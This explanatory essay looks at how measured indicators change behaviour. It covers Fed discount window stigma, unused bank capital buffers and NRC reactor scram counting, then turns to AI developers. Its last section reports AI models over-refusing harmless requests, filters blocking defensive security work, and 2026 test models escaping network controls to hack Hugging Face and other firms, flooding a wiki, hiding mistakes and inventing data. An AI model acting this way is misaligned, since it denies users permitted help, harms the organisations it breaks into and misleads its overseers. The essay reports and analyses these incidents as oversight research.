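In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the Fed tried again to get banks to use its discount window. It removed the penalty, cut the window's rate to 0.25% and replaced the district totals with a single national one. The eight largest American banks announced that they had borrowed from the window, hoping to "break the stigma" for other banks.

*Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) examines individual transactions in the federal funds market, where banks lend to each other overnight. On 20 March, three days after the largest banks' announcement, domestic banks still borrowed 83% of their federal funds at rates above the window's. However, the average premium that month was only 6 basis points, and as many as 165 institutions had loans from the window on a single day. Premiums had almost disappeared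 by the end of the year. The Fed's measures may well have helped, but the Fed was also putting large amounts of money into the markets, which would have reduced the premiums anyway.

The premiums returned in mid-2022, months before several American banks failed in March 2023, and they were still common in mid-2024. In the last year of the data, banks with less than $50 billion in assets paid more than the window's rate for about half of their federal funds. The average premium was 13 basis points on $1.3 billion a day. The study estimates that this cost the banks nearly $500 million, but that figure seems to treat the annual premium as a daily one. At 13 basis points a year, the premium on $1.3 billion of overnight loans comes to less than $5,000 a day, or a little under $2 million for the year. So these banks paid little to avoid the window, and they may have paid part of that for convenience,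 because a federal funds loan needs no collateral.

Lack of preparation explains little of why banks avoid the discount window. In the spring of 2023, banks that borrowed elsewhere at rates above the window's could have borrowed 76% of that money at the window, using collateral they had already pledged there.

The loans were also a poor sign of trouble. Between 2014 and 2024, 0.7% of all banks in the data failed, compared with 0.4% of those that had borrowed at the window and 2.4% of those that had paid more than the window's rate to borrow elsewhere. Only 49 banks failed, and lenders charge weak banks more, which would explain some of the 2.4%. Emergency loans may also have saved some of the borrowers. Still, a creditor that pulled its money from every bank that used the window would mostly have been leaving sound banks. Creditors probably remember cases like First Republic Bank, which had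 $63.5 billion in loans from the window a few weeks before it failed in 2023.

### The buffers that banks left alone in 2020

When the pandemic began, supervisors around the world invited banks to use their capital buffers. In June 2020 the European Central Bank said it had helped free €610 billion by letting banks run below their buffer requirements (Davies, *Banks question capital buffers after stressful year*). A year later, *Basel Capital Compromise For Banks* (2021), by the credit-rating agency S&P, reported that no major bank had used its regulatory buffers.

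Most banks may not have needed to use their buffers. Governments guaranteed loans and let borrowers postpone payments, which kept losses low, while regulators relaxed capital rules and limited dividends. The Delors Centre (2021), a think tank in Berlin, notes that the average capital ratio of euro area banks rose by about 0.6 percentage points in 2020, to 15.4%. A bank whose capital is growing has no need to draw on its buffer, so the invitation to do so was never properly tested.

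A better test is whether banks closer to the threshold lent less than others. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the international rules, reviewed several studies of the pandemic in *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022). Berróspide and colleagues found that American banks with below-median *headroom* (capital above all requirements and buffers) held back lending to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4 percentage points relative to other banks, and were 4.6 points more likely to end a lending relationship. In the euro area, Couaillier and colleagues found that the quarter of banks with the least headroom cut lending to companies by about 3.5 points relative to other banks. Companies that depended on those banks ended up with less credit overall, so other banks had not made up the difference. But Duncan and colleagues found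 no significant relationship between headroom and lending in a broad set of American banks.

The Committee's own data gave a weak result. Across 152 banks in 20 countries, those with above-median headroom increased their lending by about 1.9 percentage points more than the rest. The gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the Committee controlled for other differences between banks, such as size and profitability. That analysis used a smaller sample, and the data were only half-yearly, which may have hidden some of the effect. The relationship also wasn't consistently stronger during the pandemic.

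A bank with little headroom may also have worse customers, or may be right to be careful. The Committee tried to separate these explanations using an older American rule, under which a bank counts as "well capitalised" only if its total capital is at least 10%. In 2005 many banks sat just above 10%, as companies bunch just inside their loan limits. The Committee compared 325 banks that slipped to between 8% and 10% during 2008–2010 with 596 that came close but stayed above. The banks that slipped lent less for years afterwards, even after adjustment for other characteristics. But they had also expanded faster before the crisis, so they probably had more bad loans. If the banks that slipped were cutting back to get above 10% again, persuading banks to enter their buffers may not keep them lending.

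The clearest sign that banks treat their buffers as minimums is how they set their targets for total capital. Among 70 euro area banks, Couaillier found no difference in how much targets rose with a larger buffer and with an equal rise in the strict minimum. A bank willing to use its buffer would raise its target less for the larger buffer. The banks' targets also rose with informal supervisory guidance, even though falling below it triggers no automatic penalty.

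Some banks cannot use the whole buffer even if they want to, because a separate rule limits a bank's total borrowing regardless of risk, and the same capital can count toward both rules. In a sample of 144 banks, about 10% would have broken the borrowing limit as soon as they began using their buffers. On average, banks could use 73% of the buffer before reaching that limit. A report by European authorities in April 2026 raised the same problem, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB and ESRB joint report on buffer usability*.

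### Why assurances were not enough

An overseer can promise not to punish a bank, but it can't promise that the bank's depositors, shareholders and creditors won't. They impose most of C, the cost of the flag. In the Committee's data, investors charged more to insure the debt of banks with less headroom, though they may just have preferred banks with more capital. A depositor may withdraw his money just because he thinks other depositors might believe the bank is weak.

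Avoidance also makes the flag a more believable sign of trouble. If sound banks stay away, most of the banks that do use an emergency tool will be in trouble, which gives the next sound bank a reason to stay away too. The Committee's survey of supervisors found 26 banks, most of them small, that had entered their capital buffers since 2017, generally because of losses or other mishaps and not by choice. Authorities wound up four, and two more were sold or up for sale. An investor who knew this record would have reason to worry about the next bank to enter its buffers.

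Banks may find it hard to trust even a supervisor's promise that they can use their buffers. Supervisors told the Committee that banks were unsure what would happen to them after they used a buffer. A bank that falls to 6.5% at its supervisor's invitation doesn't know how soon the supervisor will expect it to return to 7%, or whether a different official will be stricter.

Habit may also matter, because bankers trained before 2003 learned to avoid the discount window if at all possible. Olivier Armantier and Charles Holt used laboratory experiments to test ways to reduce the stigma, and concluded that even making the loans free might not fully remove it (Reuters, *NY Fed report warns discount window stigma may never go away*, 2024).

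### What authorities have tried

Authorities can make a flag harder to see. Since 2010, American law has required the Fed to name discount window borrowers after a two-year delay, and the Bank of England has extended its delay to five quarters. The New York evidence suggests that secrecy helps. But the premiums returned in 2022, even though the Fed was publishing only a national total. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, still listed the weekly figures among the things that discourage borrowing, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Secrecy also deprives creditors of a warning about the few borrowers that are failing.

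Lending to many banks at once has worked better. Armantier and colleagues point out that a fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners, so outsiders could not single one out, and that a bank that needed cash immediately would not wait three days for it. The joint borrowing by the eight largest banks in 2020 lacked these protections. Everyone knew those banks did not need the money, so their borrowing gave outsiders little reason to think that a small bank borrowing the following week was also sound. The auctions may still have carried some stigma, but Hu and Zhang (2018), in *Borrowing Stigma and Lender of Last Resort Policies*, also conclude from a theoretical model that the auction and the window would carry different amounts of it.

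For capital, authorities can lower the threshold. Some countries require an extra buffer in good times and cancel it in bad ones. If a bank has 7.5% capital and its requirement falls from 8% to 7%, it now meets the requirement, so it faces no limits on dividends and has nothing to explain. Seven of the eight countries that had or had announced such a buffer reduced or cancelled it in early 2020. The Committee found that cuts in capital requirements generally supported lending during the pandemic. The evidence for this particular buffer was weaker, perhaps because few countries had used it and the amounts were small.

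Another idea is to make borrowing routine. According to the *Discount Window Preparedness Act Bill Summary* (2026) from Senator Warner's office, a 2024 bill would have required banks with more than $100 billion in assets to take a test loan every quarter, and those with $10 billion to $100 billion to take one twice a year. The bill left out smaller banks, although they have lately shown the most stigma. Armantier expects required borrowing to make banks better prepared for a crisis but not necessarily to end the stigma, according to MNI's *Mandate No Cure For Discount Window Stigma*. If creditors can tell a scheduled test from a large loan in a bad week, the tests will not make the large loan look more normal.

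In March 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed letting banks count some of their borrowing capacity at the discount window toward the liquidity coverage ratio. In the earlier example, a bank whose ratio had fallen to 95% could return to 105% by counting $10 billion of that capacity. Bowman argued at the time that the current rules lead banks to hoard safe assets instead of lending (Roland, 2026, *US Fed mulls basic changes to bank discount window, Bowman says*). The proposal would remove one reason to hoard, but banks would still have to be willing to use the window when they needed cash.

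ABA Banking Journal's *Fed updates BIC program as part of discount window modernization* (2026) reported that in August the Fed also simplified the forms banks use to pledge loans as collateral. The simpler forms should help banks that had never prepared to borrow from the Fed. They are less likely to change the conduct of banks that paid more to borrow elsewhere in 2023, since the collateral those banks already had at the Fed would have covered most of what they borrowed.

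## Nuclear plants and the counting of emergency shutdowns

A nuclear plant that delayed an emergency shutdown to protect its record could endanger people living nearby, whereas a bank that avoids the central bank's emergency loans usually loses only a little money. American plants report how often they shut down a reactor in an emergency, and the count includes shutdowns that operators order as a precaution. In 2000 some people in the industry warned that counting these might make an operator hesitate to order one.

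### Colors and inspections

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, began its Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000. Plants now report data on 17 indicators every quarter, and the NRC publishes a table of each plant's color on each indicator. According to the NRC's technical basis for the indicators, green means that a plant needs no additional oversight, white may bring more oversight, yellow requires specific action by the NRC, and red means an unacceptable loss of safety margin. The NRC grades inspectors' findings on the same four colors, so a plant can get a color other than green from either its reported data or an inspection.

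The NRC's first response is mild. Early in 2021 it moved the Callaway plant in Missouri up one category after three emergency shutdowns in nine months, as GlobalSpec reported. Plants in that category get additional inspections and a check on how they corrected their problems. In the decision rule, C is therefore fairly low at the first threshold and rises as the evidence of trouble grows. By contrast, a transplant program with a second bad report could lose its Medicare funding. An extra inspection also suits an indicator that is often wrong, because inspectors can stop if they find no problem.

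According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC drew the line between green and white where 95% of reactors had historically done better, and based the higher lines mostly on the risk of an accident. A white rating therefore means that a plant's record is unusual, but the plant may still be safe.

### How the NRC counts scrams

Nuclear engineers call an emergency shutdown a *scram*. Rods that absorb neutrons move rapidly into the reactor core and stop the chain reaction. The protection system scrams the reactor automatically when a measurement passes a set limit, and operators can also do it themselves, which is a *manual scram*. The indicator is

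scrams in the past four quarters ÷ hours of operation in those quarters × 7,000

The indicator counts only unplanned scrams that happen while the reactor is *critical*, meaning that its chain reaction is sustaining itself. It is a rate per 7,000 critical hours, which is about a year's operation at 80% availability. A plant is rated white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25.

| Scrams | Hours of operation | Rate | Color |
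|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 2.6 | Green |
| 3 | 6,800 | 3.1 | White |
| 4 | 8,000 | 3.5 | White |
| 7 | 8,000 | 6.1 | Yellow |

Like the plant in the second row, Callaway had three scrams and fewer hours than normal. A plant with three scrams can thus turn white by staying shut longer, even if it does so to make a more careful repair. To limit this problem, the NRC calculates no rate for a plant with fewer than 2,400 hours, since a single scram could then turn it white.

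Some scrams have little to do with how a plant is run. After the blackout of August 2003, plants had to count scrams caused by the failing power grid, according to the NRC's *Archived FAQs*, a collection of rulings on what counts. A reactor can also turn white by chance. America's roughly 100 reactors had 92 scrams in 2000, or about 0.9 each. If scrams came at random at that rate, a reactor running most of the year would have about a 1.3% chance of four or more, enough to turn it white with nothing wrong.

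### The worry about manual scrams

On 28 March 2000, days before the new process began, senior NRC and industry managers met to discuss the scram indicators. Some industry representatives argued that counting manual scrams could send operators the wrong message. During an upset, an operator might delay a necessary scram to keep it off the plant's record. These representatives also stood to gain from a narrower count, but their concern could still be valid.

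The industry proposed to count "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead. NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) defined these as unplanned shutdowns, by any method, that took the reactor out of operation within 15 minutes after the operators or the protection system began to stop the chain reaction. The new wording dropped "scram", presumably so that the shutdown method would no longer matter.

Plants with 21 reactors tested the wording for six months from October 2000. The NRC set five criteria, and one of them was that the new indicators should reduce the potential for unintended consequences without introducing others. NRC (2002) reported the results:

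- Both versions of the count picked up the same eight scrams during the test.
- When NRC staff went back through the 92 scrams of 2000, they found 13 that plants would probably not have reported under the new wording. A simple clarification would have recovered six. The working group of NRC and industry staff tried to write one for the other seven and failed.
- The new wording did not resolve the worry about hesitation, and the NRC thought it would probably increase any potential for unintended consequences.

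The NRC did not explain that last judgment in detail, but the 15-minute limit may be one reason, since an operator who wanted to keep a shutdown from being counted could have taken 16 minutes to complete it. The NRC kept the existing indicator, which includes manual scrams.

The test could not have shown whether counting manual scrams makes operators hesitate. It compared two ways of recording scrams while the NRC kept judging the 21 reactors by the old indicator, so their operators faced the same incentive as before. Eight scrams would also have been too few to reveal a change in conduct.

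### Evidence of hesitation

The only evidence that operators changed their behavior is a stated concern. Neither NRC notice describes an operator who hesitated to shut down a reactor, and the 2002 notice mentions hesitation only as a possibility that people had raised.

The incentive was real in at least some cases. In May 2001 the NRC ruled on one in which a plant was reducing power for a planned refueling, and its normal procedure was to finish with a manual scram at 25% power. At 28%, operators heard of a fault that they believed would soon cause an automatic scram, and they scrammed the reactor immediately. The fault turned out to be minor. The plant still had to count the scram because it came above 25%. If the operators had waited a little longer, they could have done the same thing for free. Later guidance, in NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2009), left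 out manual scrams at or below 35% power that belong to a normal operating procedure. A scram in response to a suspected fault would probably still count. (NEI is the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.)

A companion indicator, which counted scrams in which a plant lost its normal way of removing heat from the reactor, gave a similar signal. In a case decided in 2005, operators testing new turbine rotors had prepared for heavy vibration. When it came, they scrammed the reactor and protected the turbine by cutting off steam, which also closed the normal path for removing heat. The ruling called the plant's preparations "commendable" but still counted the event.

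Under the decision rule, we would expect the most hesitation at plants that have already had three scrams in the past year, since a fourth would usually turn them white. A plant that had none before the current scram would need three more in the following nine months, and at the average rate for 2000 the chance of that is only about 3%. Researchers could therefore search control room logs for times when conditions called for a manual scram but operators did not start one, and compare plants near the threshold with the rest. The scram count cannot show these cases because it leaves out faults that clear while the operator waits.

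Even proof that operators hesitated to scram a reactor would not show that the indicator caused the hesitation. The Callaway plant can generate 1,194 megawatts, so at $30 per megawatt-hour a day's output is worth about $860,000. A company that loses that much each day its reactor is down has a reason to avoid scrams even if nobody counts them.

### Power changes and the 72-hour rule

The NRC also counts unplanned changes in power, because under other conditions they could have challenged the plant's safety systems. A change counts if it exceeds 20% of full power and begins less than 72 hours after staff discover the problem that caused it. A plant with more than six per 7,000 hours is rated white.

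Suppose staff find a failing pump at noon on Monday, and the repair requires cutting power by 30%. If they cut power on Wednesday, the plant records an unplanned change. If they wait until Thursday afternoon, it doesn't. The rule is meant to separate surprises from planned work, and three days is roughly how long a plant needs to assess a fault and prepare a repair. Waiting can be safer, since a rushed repair carries its own risks. But if the plant is ready on Wednesday, the rule gives it a reason to run the failing pump for another day.

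A plant's license limits how far it can exploit this. When important safety equipment fails, the license often sets a deadline for reducing power or shutting down. In one question the NRC received in 1999, the deadline was seven hours. The incentive to wait therefore applies mostly to faults that the license allows a plant to keep running with for days.

The industry brought a paper on this indicator to a public meeting in June 2000, according to *Reactor Oversight Process Summary of Public Meeting Held on June 14, 2000* (Spector, 2000). But the test that began that October covered only the scram indicators, and the NRC's notices of 2000 and 2002 do not mention a problem with plants delaying power cuts. The case that the 72-hour rule causes such delays rests only on the rule's wording, so it is weaker than the case about scrams. Since then, the NRC and the industry have mostly adjusted which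 power changes count. The 2013 guideline revised the list, and the current one clarifies what happens when a plant uses a planned power cut to fix something unrelated.

### Profitable acts and protective acts

A company that cancels a factory to stay within its debt limit gives up profit, but its lender wants repayment, which the cancellation may even make more likely. An operator who delays a scram, or emergency shutdown, gives up safety, which the NRC created the indicator to protect. If many operators did this, the scram rate would fall and the NRC would see an improvement while the risk of an accident rose.

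The value of a protective act is also harder to see. Suppose an early scram reduces the chance of a $100 billion accident by 1 in 100,000. On average it is worth $1 million, but almost every time there would have been no accident anyway, and the plant's staff see only the lost output and the mark on its record. An operator who waits will nearly always seem to have been right, so operators won't learn from experience that waiting is a mistake.

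Lenders can accept some lost investment in exchange for an early warning, but when a measure counts protective acts, the overseer needs to check what happens to the count if the organization does nothing. The NRC's critics did not mention that counting manual and automatic scrams alike leaves operators very little to gain by waiting. Suppose a fault has a 90% chance of causing an automatic scram within minutes. A manual scram adds one to the count, and waiting adds 0.9 on average. If the NRC counted only automatic scrams, operators would have good reason to act early, but they could keep almost any upset out of the count by scramming manually first.

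The problem remains for faults that will probably clear by themselves, because waiting usually avoids a counted scram altogether, as it would have in the 28% case. The NRC could exempt precautionary scrams that inspectors judge reasonable, but then it would have to argue with plants about each one.

### The safeguards in 2026

Plants still count both manual and automatic scrams. The NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance* directs them to the eighth revision of the industry guideline, in force since 1 January 2025. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), an April 2026 paper for the Nuclear Energy Institute, confirms that the main indicator covers all unplanned scrams of both kinds.

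Plants can challenge a definition by submitting a question, which NRC and industry staff discuss in public meetings. Approved answers become part of the guideline, and the two sides settled more than 50 questions between 2013 and 2024, according to NEI (2024). This lets the NRC fix a bad definition without rewriting the whole system. It also gives the plants a say in how the NRC measures them, though the NRC doesn't always agree with them. In 2024 the industry asked for clearer examples of manual scrams that belong to a normal shutdown, but removed the examples from the draft guideline after the NRC raised questions.

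Inspectors are the other safeguard. Under the NRC's inspection manual, they compare the scrams a plant reports with its separate reports of unusual events, and check that it has counted power changes properly. Riti adds that every unplanned scram leads to at least a follow-up inspection, so even a plant that stays green has to explain the scram. Part of C therefore comes with every scram, which would weaken the link between hesitation and the threshold.

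Riti uses these inspections to argue that the NRC should drop the companion indicator, which has counted scrams with complications since 2007. That indicator's threshold has no direct link to accident risk, and it accounted for four of the eight questions that plants had submitted since 2022. It replaced the heat-removal indicator partly because of concerns about operators' decisions, so dropping it would remove another number that operators might worry about. The proposal was still under review on 23 April 2026, according to the NRC's *ROP Task Force FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2026).

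The NRC voted on 25 March 2026 for changes that, together with others made in 2025 or proposed for security, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). It justifies the cut by the industry's improved performance since 2000. In *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the changes to take effect in the next inspection cycle and says the NRC wants regional inspectors to be able to work on licensing as well. Fewer routine hours may matter little for scrams, which bring inspectors to the plant anyway, but they matter more when an operator has waited out a fault, because the only trace may be a few lines in a log that nobody has a particular reason to read.

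## AI developers and their models under published safety measures

In AI, the nearest match to a surgeon who turns away a risky patient is a chatbot that refuses a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. Researchers call this *over-refusal*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Developers also have to decide what to reveal about their models. In 2026, several each had to choose whether to tell the public that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests.

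### How a model learns to refuse harmless requests

To make a language model safer, developers train it on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns to react to cues in those requests, and some of the cues are harmless. If many of the harmful examples begin with "How do I kill", the model may learn to refuse anything that begins this way, including a question about closing a frozen program.

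*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divided the refusals in training examples into a statement that the model won't help and an explanation of why, and found that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. One likely reason is that the same statement fits any request, while an explanation usually mentions a danger that harmless requests don't contain.

Developers can also reduce over-refusal after training. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, found that when a model wrongly refuses, the opening words of a helpful answer are still among its candidates for the next word. Their method adjusts the model's choice among those candidates. On five sets of test questions, it lowered refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% on average, while refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13%.

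Filters are another source of refusals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous uses) and decides how readily they block. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had chosen "a wider safety margin" for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and that the classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses. This choice resembles a company's decision to stay well inside its debt limit in case of bad luck. But Anthropic's stated reason was what an attacker might do with the model, not how a published score would look.

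The decision rule describes developers better than it describes models. A model that refuses to explain how to stop a Python program makes no calculation, unlike a surgeon worried about a report card. It learned the habit in training and will refuse even if nobody is evaluating it. Over-refusal therefore shows that penalizing one kind of error can produce more of the opposite kind, but not that an organization gave up something useful to avoid a flag. A developer may make that calculation when it decides how heavily to penalize each error, but its reasons can't be inferred from refusal rates.

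### Measuring both kinds of error

A developer judged only on how its model handles harmful requests could get a perfect score with a model that refuses everything. Researchers built XSTest and OR-Bench, both published in 2024, to catch this using harmless requests that contain risky-looking words. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured both refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones across several benchmarks and model families.

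Anthropic's system cards, which it publishes with new models, report both how often a model responds safely to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 had responded safely to 98.76% of harmful requests, against 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, covers 16 policy areas and seven languages. Its harmless requests are all on sensitive subjects, so the refusal rates below are a poor measure of refusals in everyday use. "Model alone" means that developers reach the model directly, without added instructions. The consumer app, claude.ai, adds safety instructions.

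| Model | Harmful requests answered safely, model alone | Same, consumer app | Harmless requests refused, model alone | Same, consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not offered | 0.03% | Not offered |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

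Every model gave fewer harmful answers in the app than on its own, but also refused more harmless requests. For every 10,000 test requests of each kind, Opus 5 gave 220 fewer harmful answers and refused 38 more harmless requests. The app's added instructions may not explain the whole difference, because Opus 5 always reasons at length before answering in the app, while the figures for the model alone mix answers with and without long reasoning.

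A model that refuses fewer harmless requests doesn't always give harmful help more often. Without added instructions, Mythos 5 made both errors less often than Sonnet 5. But Opus 5, also without added instructions, refused 26 fewer of every 10,000 harmless requests than Opus 4.8 did, and gave harmful help on 112 more of every 10,000 harmful ones. Anthropic traced Opus 5's lower safety score mainly to answers about illegal drugs and eating disorders that sometimes gave too much detail.

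Whether that was a good trade-off depends on how often people send each kind of request. If users sent 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive topics for every harmful one, Opus 5 would avoid about 230 unnecessary refusals for each extra harmful answer. Someone would still have to judge whether one harmful answer does more damage than 230 refusals, and it might if the request were about a weapon.

### Whether publishing the rate has lowered it

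The rate at which Anthropic's models refuse harmless requests has risen with some releases and fallen with others, according to the company's published figures. In late 2025 it rose from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, on coding requests related to computer security, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A month later Opus 5 refused harmless requests less often than Opus 4.8, both on its own and in the app.

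Most of these figures cannot be combined into a single series. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced harder tests of the model's safeguards, and the company warns that routine changes to its tests also alter the scores of older models. Only models tested together, like the five in the table, are safe to compare. Their rates without added instructions are all below 0.6%, which could be because the developer watches the number or because its training methods improved for reasons unrelated to publication. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give the same requests to models from developers that publish the rate and from developers that don't, before and after publication began.

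The published refusal rate also leaves out requests blocked by filters, because Anthropic tested the models in the table without the filters it uses in production. This makes a large difference for Fable 5, which had the lowest refusal rate in the table. Anthropic sampled real conversations about computer security, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and found that Fable 5's filters blocked significantly more of that work than Opus 5's did. Anyone choosing by the table alone would pick Fable 5 as the model least likely to turn away a harmless user, even though it was more likely than Opus 5 to block defensive security work.

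Anthropic has since made some of its filters less strict. Opus 5's filters allow users to search source code for vulnerabilities, which defenders do routinely. Fable 5.1's filters block fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still block more than Opus 5's. Anthropic reported these comparisons in the same documents as its scores for harmful requests, so readers can see both the harmless uses that stricter settings block and the harm they prevent.

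Refusing to help cyber defenders can do serious harm. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reports that when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, it couldn't rely on an American model for its forensic work and used one from the Chinese company Z.ai. If safety filters were the reason, they hindered a company that was defending itself against another AI system. Hugging Face found a substitute, so it lost time and choice but not the whole benefit of using a model.

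### What developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, models the company was testing got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Later disclosures came through different channels.

| Incident | When the public learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | 21 July | OpenAI announced its models' role |
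| Anthropic models enter three organizations' systems | 30 July | Anthropic announced it after its own review |
| A Meta model enters another company's service | 5 August | Meta confirmed it in a statement |
| OpenAI agents post on a dormant German wiki | 4 September | Outside researchers published it, and OpenAI acknowledged it the next day |
| Six smaller OpenAI incidents | 16 September | OpenAI announced them |
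| A Google model enters three companies' systems | 18 September | Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report |
| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | October | Anthropic announced it and reported it to the government |

OpenAI volunteered its account of the Hugging Face attack, but it probably could not have kept its part secret. Hugging Face had itself detected and stopped the attack, and the FBI knew about it before OpenAI noticed, according to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026).

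After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organizations, in cases going back to April, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests*. Two of the organizations had not noticed anything, so Anthropic could have stayed silent more easily than OpenAI. It suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, contacted the organizations on 27 July and went public three days later.

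Anthropic's models had reached the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, the Israeli start-up Irregular, which also tested models for Meta and Google. According to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026), Meta issued a statement on 5 August that blamed Irregular's configuration of the test. The Information, a technology news site, reported further details from unnamed sources. It is unclear whether Meta would have commented without press interest.

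Google was the clearest case of a developer staying silent in public. Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July, but the company did not make them public until the Wall Street Journal reported them seven weeks later. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google considered public disclosure unnecessary because its model had not damaged the companies. Google also said that the model had stopped in all three cases. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reported that Google had notified the authorities and the three companies.

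Irregular later said that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue. OpenAI's breaches in this group happened during Irregular's tests, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that one faulty test environment is mostly a problem of managing a supplier, whereas four developers losing control of four models would be a matter of capability. Anyone who counted announcements would have counted four failures. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit this explanation, because OpenAI's models got past working controls there.

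OpenAI's record was mixed. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a policy on reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It published the policy on 16 September, along with six more incidents, including cases in which models hid mistakes or invented data. OpenAI had discovered one of these on 9 August, one on 9 July and others on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, so the public learned of them 38 to 114 days later.

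### What it cost to come forward

Disclosure helped people outside the disclosing company. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and two organizations learned of a break-in as a result. Irregular informed Google after learning of the Hugging Face attack, and the three companies that Google's model had entered then found out. The disclosing developer gains little from these benefits, so V is large and v is small in the decision rule.

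Developers also faced consequences for disclosing problems. Cybersecurity experts accused OpenAI and Anthropic of sloppy safeguards, and Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that both pause development. Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the breach. It puts the number of states demanding evidence at 15.

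Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene, and the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, notes that a draft of the FRONTIER Act already existed in June, so OpenAI's disclosure did not cause the whole response. The bills would also apply to developers that had disclosed nothing, so the burden would not fall only on those that had.

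To decide whether silence pays, a developer would compare the cost of coming forward, K, with the chance p that someone else reveals the incident, multiplied by the cost L of being found out. Silence is cheaper if

K > p × L

Suppose coming forward costs $20 million and being found out costs $50 million. Silence is then cheaper on average if p, the chance of being found out, is below 40%. In Google's case, Irregular, the authorities and the three companies all knew, so at least five outside parties could have let the story out. If each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, p would be about 41%. An incident that only the developer knows about is much easier to hide, so outsiders are least likely to hear of the cases in which silence is cheaper.

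We cannot tell from the 2026 cases whether K was larger than L. OpenAI faced the most scrutiny, but it also had the worst incident, a break-in at Hugging Face that officials would probably have investigated however they heard about it. Anthropic and Google are easier to compare, because they used the same vendor, had the same fault, and each had three victims. Anthropic disclosed first and faced the calls for a pause, while Google faced headlines about its delay. But Anthropic's models did more damage, including the theft of a company's database, and the public had already read several similar stories by the time Google's came out.

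Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how regulators, customers and investors treat incidents that developers report themselves with how they treat similar incidents that others expose. Outside auditors could also search a sample of each developer's test records and count the incidents that never became public. Gregory Allen, a former US defense official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic found its hacks "because they started looking for them" and that nobody knows how common such hacks are. If overseers rank developers by the number of incidents they disclose, the developers that search hardest will look worst, much as counting manual scrams can penalize a careful nuclear operator.

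The law left developers mostly free to choose whether to disclose dangerous model behavior. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, no general American rule requires them to disclose it before it causes concrete harm. Listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding that it matters to investors. The European Union's code for AI developers sets deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for other serious harm. Those reports go to officials, so a developer can meet the code without public embarrassment. The wiki posts would not have fitted cleanly into any of the code's categories.

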